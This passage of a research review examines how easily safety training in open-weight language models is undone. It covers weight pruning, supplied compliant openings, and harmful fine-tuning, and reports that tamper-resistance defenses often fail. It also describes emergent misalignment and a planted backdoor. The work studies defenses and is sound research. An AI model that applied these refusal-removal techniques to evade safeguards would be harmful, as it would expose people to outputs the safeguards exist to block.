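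The favorable exponents are fitted across the whole range of sizes, and most of the advantage comes from the smaller models. Among models from 7B up, the exponents for false answers and for stated wishes rise to about 0.6, and the fitted curves for both have a slope close to 1 at 72B. Canale proves that something like this should happen whenever a burden is a sum of several power laws, because the steepest term gradually dominates the sum. A fit to small models therefore underestimates the trend in large ones.

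The result for false answers is also weakened by the large models starting close to the 10% target. Before any correction, the rate of false answers fell from 53% in the smallest model to 12% in the largest. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own starting rate, the exponent was 0.57, with an interval too wide to support a verdict. A replication on five Qwen3 base models up to 14B reached the verdict "scaling helps" for both false answers and stated wishes, though the verdict for stated wishes depended on the smallest model.

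These exponents measure how much training it takes to install a behavior, not how fragile the behavior is. A behavior that takes little training to install might take just as little to remove. Larger models needed fewer examples to correct false answers and stated wishes, and they may also need less data to learn harmful behavior. Canale's survey of earlier work lists a data-poisoning result of this kind, in which larger models were more susceptible across a range of 1.5B to 72B parameters.

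The same survey lists several well-known fragility results as having no reported size trend. They include the pruning experiments of Wei and colleagues, the removal of GPT-3.5 Turbo's guardrails with ten harmful examples, and the finding that safety training often changes only the first few words of a response. Wei and colleagues tested two model sizes, which is too few to establish a trend.

Canale's exponents offer a way to test whether the number of weights whose deletion ends refusal is fixed or is a fixed share of the model. If that number grows as N^ρ, where N is the total number of weights, a fixed number gives ρ = 0 and a fixed share gives ρ = 1. The two Llama 2 models give about 0.2, with no way to calculate a margin of error. Under Canale's formula for precision, if each measured number is typically off by a factor of 1.5, four sizes spread evenly between 1.5B and 32B would determine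 ρ only to within about ±0.8, which is too imprecise to distinguish a fixed number from a fixed share. Seven sizes spanning a hundredfold range would narrow that to about ±0.26.

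## Comparisons across alignment methods and training stages

Comparing model sizes within one family reveals little about alignment training, which is usually similar at every size. Following one model through successive stages of training is a better test. Orgad and colleagues did this with OLMo-3-7B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes checkpoints from each stage. As alignment training proceeded, they could remove harmful answers with less and less damage to other abilities, but this doesn't mean that refusal became harder to remove.

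### Six checkpoints of one model

Each of the six checkpoints follows one training stage: pretraining, a further round called mid-training, an extension to longer texts, SFT, DPO and RL. At each checkpoint, Orgad and colleagues measured how far pruning could reduce harmful answers to AdvBench requests with prefilling while lowering trivia accuracy by at most five points.

| Checkpoint | Harmfulness before pruning | Reduction | Responses with a refusal or warning |
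|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.70 | 37.1% | 33% → 8% |
| Mid-training | 0.65 | 46.4% | 45% → 13% |
| Longer texts | 0.67 | 70.4% | 50% → 58% |
| SFT | 0.59 | 82.4% | 46% → 96% |
| DPO | 0.28 | 98.0% | 79% → 99% |
| RL | 0.45 | 99.1% | 87% → 99% |

The percentage reduction in harmfulness grows at every stage, but each percentage is relative to a different starting score. The 98.0% reduction after DPO is a drop of 0.27 on the harmfulness scale, while the 82.4% reduction after SFT is a drop of 0.48. The last column shows that pruning made the two earliest checkpoints refuse less and the SFT checkpoint refuse almost always, so pruning may have reduced harmfulness after SFT mainly by strengthening refusal.

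To find out, Orgad and colleagues repeated the test on the last three checkpoints with refusal disabled:

| Checkpoint | Harmfulness before pruning | Reduction, up to 5 points lost | Reduction, up to 10 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.60 | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| DPO | 0.64 | 83.1% | 94.1% |
| RL | 0.62 | 72.8% | 95.6% |

This comparison is fairer because the three checkpoints start at nearly the same level. The 38.5% after SFT is close to the 37.1% after pretraining, where pruning had not increased refusal. SFT may therefore have taught the model to refuse while leaving the mechanism for producing harmful answers largely unchanged.

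Orgad and colleagues propose that the separation develops in two stages. Alignment training first creates a refusal gate, which pruning can strengthen. Further training then concentrates the critical parts of harmful generation in a small set of weights that pruning can remove. RL added little, which they attribute to its lack of further refusal training.

The series can't show that DPO itself causes the second stage, because the DPO checkpoint has had more training than the SFT checkpoint, and on different data. Orgad and colleagues say that a more controlled experiment is needed to establish the cause. One design would start three copies from the SFT checkpoint and give them equal numbers of updates. The first would get DPO on safety examples, the second more SFT on the preferred answers alone, and the third DPO on pairs unrelated to safety. If only the first copy showed the second-stage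 change, DPO on safety examples would be the likely cause.

The increase from 46.4% to 70.4% is another complication because it occurred when training was extended to longer texts, before post-training began. Training for an unrelated purpose can apparently also change the result, at least when refusal is still in place.

Results from other model families give partial support. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which had no explicit safety training, resembles OLMo after SFT. Pruning it with refusal disabled reduced harmful answers by only about 40% within the ten-point limit. Instruction training alone evidently doesn't produce the separation, although Mistral and OLMo also differ in design and pretraining data. In Llama-3.1-8B, pruning with refusal in place and a five-point limit reduced harmful answers by 47.5% in the pretrained model and 92.2% in the chat version.

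Qwen2.5-14B fits this pattern less well, because the same test gave reductions of 93.5% for the pretrained model and 96.3% for the chat version. The pretrained model already refused or gave a warning in 48% of its responses, and Orgad and colleagues infer that its pretraining data contained examples relevant to alignment. However, OLMo had a similar rate after mid-training (45%), and its reduction was only about half as large. The refusal rate before pruning is therefore a poor guide to how separable a model's harmful answers are.

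### Separable harm and sturdy refusal

Greater separability would help a developer remove harmful abilities from a model, but it does not protect against someone who wants to remove refusal. With refusal disabled by deleting weights and a compliant opening supplied, OLMo-3-7B had harmfulness scores between 0.60 and 0.64 at all three post-training checkpoints, not far below the pretrained model's 0.70. DPO and RL did not make refusal more resistant to deletion, though these scores do not show whether the later checkpoints required deleting more weights. RL also made the intact model easier to jailbreak with a supplied opening, raising its harmfulness from 0.28 to 0.45, although its harmful answers remained about as separable as before.

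*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested robustness more directly. It applied nine attacks, most of them forms of fine-tuning, to 21 open models of up to eight billion parameters, and tuned each attack to each model. It counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by at most 10%. For every model, at least one of these attacks raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74.

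Post-training had a small and inconsistent effect on these results. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the post-trained Qwen3-4B scored 0.76 and its pretrained version scored 0.84. Under the worst attack, they scored 0.85 and 0.89. Other Qwen3 sizes showed a similar pattern, partly because the post-trained models refused more and partly because their harmful answers were of lower quality.

In Llama 3, by contrast, the chat models usually ended up slightly more harmful than the pretrained ones. Hossain and colleagues found that the two kinds of model refused at similar rates after the attacks, but that the chat models wrote better answers. Meta's extensive safety training had made little difference to how often the attacked models refused.

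A smaller test suggests that this also holds for larger models. Under one fine-tuning attack, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B Llama model, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8B Qwen model.

### Safety beyond the first few words

One explanation for this fragility is that alignment training mostly changes how a response begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared how aligned and pretrained models predict each token (a word or word fragment) of the same harmful answers. The predictions differed most at the first few tokens. Pretraining had already taught Llama-2-7B how to continue a refusal. The pretrained model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but to only 2.1% when its response had to begin with an apology and the words "but I cannot".

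The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(opening | x) × P(rest | x, opening)

The probability of an answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Training can make the answer very unlikely by lowering only the first probability. If it falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the whole answer becomes 500 times less likely. But if someone supplies the opening, the rest is as likely to follow as it was before that training.

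Qi, Panda and colleagues tried to shrink the second factor as well. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat further on 256 harmful requests. Half the time the target response was just a refusal, and half the time it began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. This taught the model to break off a harmful answer it had begun. They also mixed in harmless instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers, and its win rate on a helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

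| Test | ASR, original model | ASR, retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied opening of 5 to 40 tokens | 42–57% | 3–5% |
| Optimized suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning that plants a backdoor, trigger present | 90.9% | 80.0% |

The retraining worked very well against supplied openings and accidental damage, but much less well against deliberate fine-tuning. The baseline was the original model rather than one trained on 256 additional ordinary refusals, so some of the gain could come from extra safety training of any kind.

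*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar deepening from applying DPO in stages. Across three models, staged DPO's total suppression of the tokens in unsafe answers was about three times that of standard DPO. Average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The staged models also resisted supplied openings better, but that test covers prompts, not changes to the weights.

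The emphasis on openings also helps explain why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal. Chat models learn to begin ordinary answers with stock phrases of agreement, but many fine-tuning datasets go straight to the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that this mismatch produces very large gradients at the first few tokens. They suspect the resulting updates also disturb the openings of refusals. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on dialogue summaries, the attack success rate (ASR) reached 22.1% after ten updates and only 25.5% after more than 600.

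Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, reached a compatible result by sorting the examples in a harmless dataset by gradient size. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 examples chosen in three ways:

| Examples | VISAGE | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.5 | 2.1% |
| Middling gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% |
| Random | 57.0 | 12.7% |
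| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% |

The order was the same for Llama-3.1-8B. The examples with the largest gradients tended to come from short-answer tasks, such as classification, where the expected reply differs most from the chat model's usual wordy style. Both groups therefore attribute much of the accidental damage to mismatched formats, which have little to do with harm.

If the first tokens matter this much, protecting them during fine-tuning should preserve refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this by multiplying the usual gradient at each token by

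w = 2σ(β · [log p_aligned − log p_current]).

Here σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the two p's are the probabilities that the original and current models assign to the training token. The factor w starts at 1 and shrinks as the current model's probability rises above the original's. A large β makes it shrink sooner. With a large β on the first five tokens and a small β elsewhere, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples left Llama-2-7B-chat with an ASR of 4.6% instead of 88.9%.

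A small β at every token gave an ASR of 86.2%, so the protection came from the constraint on the opening. A large β at every token lowered ASR to 0.5%, but the model barely learned, scoring 2.1% instead of 41.7% after fine-tuning on mathematics. The method also depends on a gradual start to training, without which ASR rose from 4.6% to 29.1%. Like adding safe examples or freezing weights, it works only where the developer controls the fine-tuning.

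### More of the same training

None of these results shows whether simply doing more alignment training would help. One theory predicts that it would, but slowly. Bach and colleagues draw on work by Ji and colleagues (2024), who describe language models as elastic, meaning that they tend to return to their pretrained behavior when later training disturbs them. In this account, each dataset a model has learned from pulls on it with a force

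F ∝ |D| · ΔD_KL,

where |D| is the size of the dataset and ΔD_KL is the change in how far the model's predictions differ from that data. Pretraining data outweigh alignment data by orders of magnitude, so they pull much harder. Doubling the alignment data would double a force that starts out comparatively tiny.

Bach and colleagues found that fine-tuning on examples with large gradients left models closer to their pretrained versions than fine-tuning on examples with medium-sized ones. The divergence was 0.14 instead of 0.18 in Qwen, and 0.51 instead of 0.68 in Llama. This fits the elastic account of the direction of drift, but it doesn't test the claim about dataset size, because all the models had the same alignment training.

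Testing that claim would require training several copies of one pretrained model on different numbers of safety examples, with the same number of updates. A second set of copies would be trained on the same examples but with different numbers of updates. Attacking every copy in the same way would show whether durability grows with the amount of data, the length of training, or neither. The OLMo checkpoints differ in both, and also in training method.

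The training method can greatly affect a model's robustness. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) report in *aiXamine* that training a model to imitate a stronger model's outputs, without also correcting the model's own outputs, reduced adversarial robustness from 56.9 to 2.6 on the same base architecture. Their test tries to mislead models by altering the wording in tasks such as sentiment analysis, so it provides only indirect evidence about refusal. It also doesn't involve changing the weights after training.

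*LoX* (2025) describes a way to strengthen alignment without any further training. The name is short for low-rank extrapolation. If ΔW is the change that alignment training made to a weight matrix, the method adds an extra multiple of its strongest directions:

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + α · Proj_k(ΔW).

Proj_k keeps the top k directions, where k is the smallest number that recovers the aligned model's safety. With α = 1, the edit doubles the alignment change along those directions. If later fine-tuning undoes a fixed amount of that change, more of it should remain than without the edit.

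Earlier results give two reasons for caution. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the strongest directions of an alignment update contributed as much to mathematical ability as to safety, so amplifying them could affect other abilities. Distance from the pretrained model is also a poor measure of protection, since harmful fine-tuning undid much of Qwen2.5-7B's safety while moving its weights far less than the distance back to the pretrained model. Moving a model farther from its pretrained weights helps only if this also moves it away from the nearest edge of the safety basin in the directions that fine-tuning takes.

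### Training against simulated attacks

Another approach is to rehearse the attack during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. The algorithm repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning run, measures how unsafe the attacked model has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. It minimizes

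λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

The first term is the average loss of safety after an attack, the second penalizes damage to ordinary abilities, and the two λs set the balance between them.

The choice of L_TR was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to raise the attacker's loss, the loss rose sharply for the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell. Training the model to make the attacked model's predictions as uncertain as possible worked better, and eventually blocked the whole simulated attack.

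TAR's best results concern hazardous knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to do badly on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for this knowledge, then fine-tuned it in up to 26 ways to restore the knowledge. The table compares TAR's biosecurity results with those of RMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge, on questions where guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Biosecurity, before attack | Biosecurity, after attack | Other subjects, before attack |
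|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

The gain for refusal was much smaller. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% without it. TAR also lowered the model's conversation rating from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Later tests reduced confidence even in the stronger result. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran the original attacks on TAR and RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful material into noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi, Wei and colleagues used the same code and protected model, but shuffled the training examples and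 repeated each attack five times. In two of the settings, the most successful run left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one.

TAR's protection of biosecurity knowledge also failed under some random seeds. Small changes to the training software, the attack settings or the format of the test prompts could greatly weaken either defense. Qi, Wei and colleagues argue that an average over runs is the wrong measure of security, because an attacker needs only one successful run. They suggest that developers limit their claims to a stated kind of attack, much as a safe might be rated to withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

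Hossain and colleagues then tested how well TAR and other defenses protect refusal. The worst-case harmfulness of a published TAR model was 0.12 lower than that of the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

They also applied seven defenses themselves to three eight-billion-parameter models. Four of the defenses left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level in both chat models. Two others reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, no better than guessing, and attacks still raised harmfulness to 0.70 or more. Their own version of TAR lowered average harmfulness after attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect in the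 other two models.

Some defenses did help against a weaker attack. Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to a short training run in which only 2% of the data was harmful, and tuned two of the defenses against it. One of them, Booster, lowered harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 in the pretrained Llama-3-8B. After a full-strength attack, harmfulness was 0.82 or higher with every version of both defenses. Such training might therefore protect a fine-tuning service that filters most harmful data, but not a model whose weights anyone can download.

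Later work has broadened evaluation. *TamperTest* tracks a model's safety throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, which can distinguish a defense that delays the loss of refusal from one that has no effect. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a goal, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity much more easily than they can fine-tune it.

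Newer defenses also have a different goal. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes that earlier methods mainly try to preserve refusal. It instead examines whether a developer can prevent a released model from later learning a chosen ability, even from harmless data, while preserving its normal usefulness.

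## Whether other behaviors learned after pretraining are just as removable

Refusal might be easy to remove simply because models learn it after pretraining. If so, any other behavior learned then, such as answering in bullet points, should be about as easy to remove, and the sparsity of safety-critical weights would not be evidence that alignment in particular is weak.

Li and Kim discuss a general form of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment only teaches it which style of answer to give. Li and Kim, by contrast, hypothesize that refusal is an unusually simple choice. General alignment has to cover a much wider range of preferences, so their hypothesis predicts that refusal depends on fewer weights than broader habits do, even after the same amount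 of training.

### How much of a fine-tuning change a skill needs

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 13 classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. They then copied selected weights from the fine-tuned model into the pretrained one, which they call grafting:

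θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_fine-tuned + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pretrained

Here γ is 1 for each weight to copy and 0 for every other weight, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. With the best γ found by search, copying fewer than 8,500 weights (0.01%) recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. With the larger training sets, the model with copied weights averaged 91.3% accuracy on single-sentence tasks and 80.9% on sentence-pair tasks, compared with 92.0% and 84.3% for the fine-tuned model.

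None of these skills involves safety, yet each fits into a much smaller share of the weights than the share Wei and colleagues deleted to end refusal. But when Panigrahi and colleagues used AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, they found no sparse graft that worked well until they added a penalty on how far the weights moved, so fine-tuning doesn't automatically concentrate a skill in a few weights. Grafting also shows only that some weights are enough to add a skill. Resetting those 8,500 weights in the fine-tuned model might not remove it, because the other changed weights could still support it.

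In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) reset a random share p of the weights changed by fine-tuning to their pretrained values and multiplied the remaining changes by 1/(1 − p). They could discard 90% of the changes with little loss in performance in models fine-tuned for instruction following, mathematics or code. At 99%, a 70B mathematics model still performed well, but the 7B and 13B versions failed.

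Suppose 1,000 changes each add 0.001 to some output, for a total of 1. Keeping a random tenth of them and multiplying each by ten leaves about 100 changes of 0.01, so the total is still 1, give or take 0.1. Larger models add up more terms, so chance errors average out better, which may be why a larger share of their changes can be dropped. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) applies the same averaging argument to the model's loss.

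This redundancy is nearly the opposite of localization. If a skill depended on a few particular weight changes, dropping changes at random would usually delete most of them. It seems that fine-tuning moves each weight only slightly and that many different subsets of the changes can produce the same skill.

The method also amounts to adding random noise, typically √(p/(1 − p)) times the size of the original change. For a change of 0.0002 per weight, dropping 90% adds noise of about 0.0006, well within the range where Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could still write code. Yu, Yu and colleagues also tried a coding model whose weights often differed from Llama 2's by more than 0.01, because it had been trained on an additional 500 billion tokens of code. Dropping only 10% of those changes reduced its HumanEval score from 63.4% to zero. The noise would often exceed 0.003, about where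 Qwen's coding score began to fall. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that random dropping works when the fine-tuning change is small compared with the width of the basin.

### How many weights later training changes

Reinforcement learning often leaves most weights unchanged, which might seem to explain why behaviors learned late depend on few weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after training with several methods, counting DPO as a form of RL. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for ordinary SFT.

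The training data mattered more than the method. Fewer weights changed when the examples resembled what the model would already write:

| Training | Examples close to the model's own output? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own filtered answers (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | Yes | 91% |
| Ordinary SFT (Llama-3.1-8B) | No | 7% |
| DPO after SFT on similar data (Llama-3.1-8B) | Yes | 81% |
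| DPO on unfamiliar data (Zephyr-7B) | No | 8% |

Training only the weights that had changed produced nearly the same model. But a change to few weights doesn't imply a sparse mechanism because, as Mukherjee and colleagues point out, the finished model still uses all its other weights. The changes also reached nearly every matrix and had almost full rank, so they were not confined to a few layers or directions. Even 5% of an eight-billion-weight model is 400 million weights, thousands of times as many as Orgad and colleagues deleted.

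Part of this sparsity comes from rounding. Most of these models store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), this format rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. RL's low learning rates keep most updates below that limit. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that the sparsity largely disappears at higher precision. It also finds that RL's larger updates consistently fall on the same weights, so rounding isn't the whole explanation. In *Sparsity Curse* (2026), the number of changed weights kept growing during RL while accuracy rose and fell, so that number is a poor measure of what a model has learned.

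The same caution applies to model size. DPO changed 18.6% of the weights in the 8B version of Tulu 3, an open chat model, and 4.8% in the 70B version, but the number of changed weights more than doubled, from about 1.5 billion to 3.4 billion. A lower learning rate for the larger model could also lower the share, because smaller updates are more likely to be lost to rounding.

### Deleting a weight does more than undo its training

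Experiments on fine-tuning changes usually reset weights to their pretrained values, whereas pruning sets them to zero. If post-training moved a weight from 0.020 to 0.021, resetting it changes it by 0.001, while pruning changes it by 0.021 and also deletes whatever pretraining had stored there. The effects can be very different. Yu, Yu and colleagues found that zeroing a random 10% of the weights in an instruction-following model with 13 billion weights lowered its win rate from 67.2% to 8.6%, even though models of this kind lose little when 90% of the fine-tuning change is discarded.

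A weight may therefore be safety-critical without safety training having changed it much, because pretraining had made it important and refusal came to depend on it. In Qi and colleagues' experiment on a base model, adding noise to the highest-scoring weights made the model less safe before it had received any safety training, which fits this possibility. A direct test would reset the safety-critical weights to their pretrained values instead of zeroing them. If refusal survived, late training could not be why those weights matter.

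Late learning also doesn't explain why harmful answers become separable. Models learn to write such answers in pretraining, and in Mistral-7B-Instruct, instruction tuning without safety training did not make them separable once refusal was disabled. The results for mathematics also showed that an ability can be localized without being learned late.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also teach a harmful disposition. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues first showed this with insecure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Secure code did not cause it, and neither did insecure code presented as teaching material, so the apparent purpose of the examples mattered as well as their content.

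Orgad and colleagues tested whether this spread depends on few weights. They used training sets of bad medical advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports, and risky financial advice. For each set, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples and collected its answers to 1,000 further prompts. They used those answers to select weights, deleted the weights from the original model, and fine-tuned it on the same 5,000 examples. They counted a response as emergent misalignment only if a judge model rated it misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the training data.

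Deleting at most 0.01% of the weights substantially reduced emergent misalignment for all three kinds of training data. For example, when a user said she had had enough of her husband, a model trained on bad medical advice suggested stealing from him, but after pruning it suggested couples therapy. Deleting random weights of similar size had no such effect. Deleting weights selected with one kind of data usually reduced misalignment from another kind too. Deleting the weights for harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, so it and compliance with harmful requests seem to rely on partly different mechanisms.

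This is good evidence that alignment is not the only behavior that depends on few weights, since a bad disposition learned from 5,000 examples does too. But it doesn't support the claim that everything learned late is easy to remove. Although pruning largely prevented the broad misalignment, the pruned models learned to give bad medical or financial advice just as well as the unpruned ones, even on the prompts used to select the weights. Both behaviors came from the same data and the same amount of training. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the researchers chose how much to delete based on its effect on the broad misalignment. They also pruned before fine-tuning, which showed that the deleted weights help misalignment to spread but didn't test whether deleting them afterwards would remove it.

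### Reversal by further fine-tuning

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a matched comparison of refusal with a harmless habit. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of either positive film reviews or safe conversation, then fine-tuned each model on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. For both habits, models with more of the original training lost the habit faster at first, before the decline leveled off. The researchers interpret this fast initial loss as a rebound toward pretraining.

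In Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, both behaviors initially declined faster in the larger models. Faster loss of refusal in a larger model is therefore weak evidence of a problem specific to safety that grows with model size.

Another of their experiments compares safety with other training more directly. They saved three successive checkpoints during SFT and trained each on answers from the others. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers always gave a lower loss than the reverse, which they take as evidence that models resist alignment. Averaged over three models and three pairs of checkpoints, the gap was 0.039 for general instructions, 0.025 for truthful answers and 0.014 for safe conversation. Losses on different kinds of text aren't strictly comparable, but safety showed no special tendency to revert. Part of the gap may also exist because the later checkpoint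 had already trained on everything the earlier one had seen.

The two habits were scored differently, so comparing them can't show which was easier to remove. The reversal data also taught the opposite behavior directly, so a model that learns to write negative reviews may not be returning to its pretrained state. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found no such return after harmless fine-tuning on about 728 million tokens. Models generally kept the rate of misaligned answers they had at the end of post-training.

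Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation that depends on the variety of a model's answers and not on their subject. In a simplified case with a single choice of next token, the force that pushes a model away from a learned behavior is

−a · Σ p_i² + (1 − a) · Σ q_i².

Here a is the probability of the behavior, p_i is the probability of next token i within answers that show it, and q_i is the same probability within answers that don't. The sum of squares is 1 if every answer uses the same token and 0.1 if ten tokens are equally likely. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, and its compliant answers begin with one of ten equally likely tokens. If all its refusals begin with the same token, the force is −0.89. If they also begin with one of ten equally likely tokens, the force is −0.08, about eleven times weaker.

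Refusals may be fragile because they are unusually uniform. If so, a harmless habit built on one stock phrase should be just as fragile. Huang and colleagues observed reversal in safety training, emergent misalignment and the positive or negative tone of text. In all three, models relearned the lost behavior faster than they had first learned it, so the reversal had not fully erased the earlier training.

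Some behaviors learned after pretraining are slow to disappear. Canale's planted backdoor usually remained after corrective fine-tuning when the examples didn't include its trigger, so how easily fine-tuning removes a behavior depends partly on whether the new examples elicit it.

### An experiment that would decide

A decisive test would start from one model that has had basic instruction training but no safety data. Researchers would train one copy to refuse harmful requests and another to decline questions about gardening, using the same refusal phrases, training method, and number of examples and updates. A third copy would learn a habit with more varied wording, such as ending each answer with a one-sentence summary. Researchers would also need to check that all three habits hold equally well on new prompts, and to account for any harmful requests the starting model already refuses.

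Researchers would then try to remove each behavior in four ways: zeroing selected weights, resetting those weights to their earlier values, adding random noise, and fine-tuning on opposing examples. They would have to search for weights equally thoroughly for every behavior and compare the behaviors at the same loss of general ability.

If the two kinds of refusal disappeared at the same point, the subject of a refusal would not affect how easily it is removed. If both disappeared well before the summary habit, that would favor explanations based on the simplicity or uniformity of refusals. If only the refusal of harmful requests proved fragile, safety training would have a weakness that the other training does not share. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would show whether that weakness grows. Alignment would be falling behind capabilities in this sense only if the gap between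 harmful-request refusals and gardening refusals widened as models got larger.

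## Experiments that put safety into pretraining

If refusal is easy to remove because models learn it last, teaching safety during pretraining should make refusal more durable. Developers can filter harmful text out of the pretraining data. They can also rewrite or label that text so that the model learns about a danger along with the reasons to avoid it. Or they can add text that shows good conduct, such as refusals or stories about trustworthy AI systems.

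Some developers still leave most safety work to post-training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, a language model whose developers removed sexual content and personal data from the pretraining text but left filters for individual harms to future work. Beam learned its safety principles in post-training from a second model trained for that purpose.

### Filtering, rewriting and labeling

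In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried all these approaches on models with 1.7 billion weights. They rated web text for harm from 0 to 5 and had another model rewrite passages scoring 1 to 3 in forms such as classroom lessons, adding context about the risks. They turned passages scoring 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those conversations into educational articles about the ethics involved.

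Before any post-training, the model with the full set of changes completed 11% of harmful prompts, compared with 44% for a model with ordinary pretraining. Instruction training that included safety examples then brought the attack success rate (ASR) of both close to zero. The difference reappeared when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics:

| Pretraining data | ASR after mathematics fine-tuning |
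|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education articles | 20.0% |

Filtering alone left the model slightly less safe than ordinary pretraining did. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

The labels are a special marker inserted at 5% of the positions in harmful passages, so that the model learned to predict the marker near harmful text. As the model generates text, a search procedure called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and repeatedly discards the half with the highest predicted probability of leading to the marker. ASR after the mathematics fine-tuning was about 8% with labels and SafeBeam, compared with about 30% when the marker appeared only in instruction training. But anyone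 who runs a downloaded model can leave SafeBeam out, so the 20.0% in the table is a better guide to the safety of the weights themselves.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of timing. The rewritten text alone came to more than 100 billion tokens, far more safety material than post-training normally includes. Some of the gain could come from the amount of this material rather than its timing. Fine-tuning on mathematics is also a mild test, because it isn't intended to remove refusal.

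O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a harsher test in *Deep Ignorance*. They fine-tuned two of Maini and colleagues' instruction-trained models on 3,900 harmful examples. One model had ordinary pretraining, and the other was pretrained on filtered data. The filtered model and its variants with added defenses were only slightly more resistant on average, and they were considerably more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance. The test didn't include the model with rewritten text, refusals and moral education, so it doesn't show whether the full method would withstand deliberate fine-tuning.

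### Missing knowledge

Filtering worked much better when O'Brien and colleagues used it to keep out specific facts. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents about dual-use biology, which has both medical and weapons applications. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a keyword list, which amounted to 8 to 9% of the total. A milder version used a classifier to restore harmless documents in the last stage of training.

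On multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology, where guessing would score 25%, the model with the milder filter scored 34% and the unfiltered model scored 44%. Their scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, differed by one point. When the questions didn't list the options, the filtered models did no better than chance.

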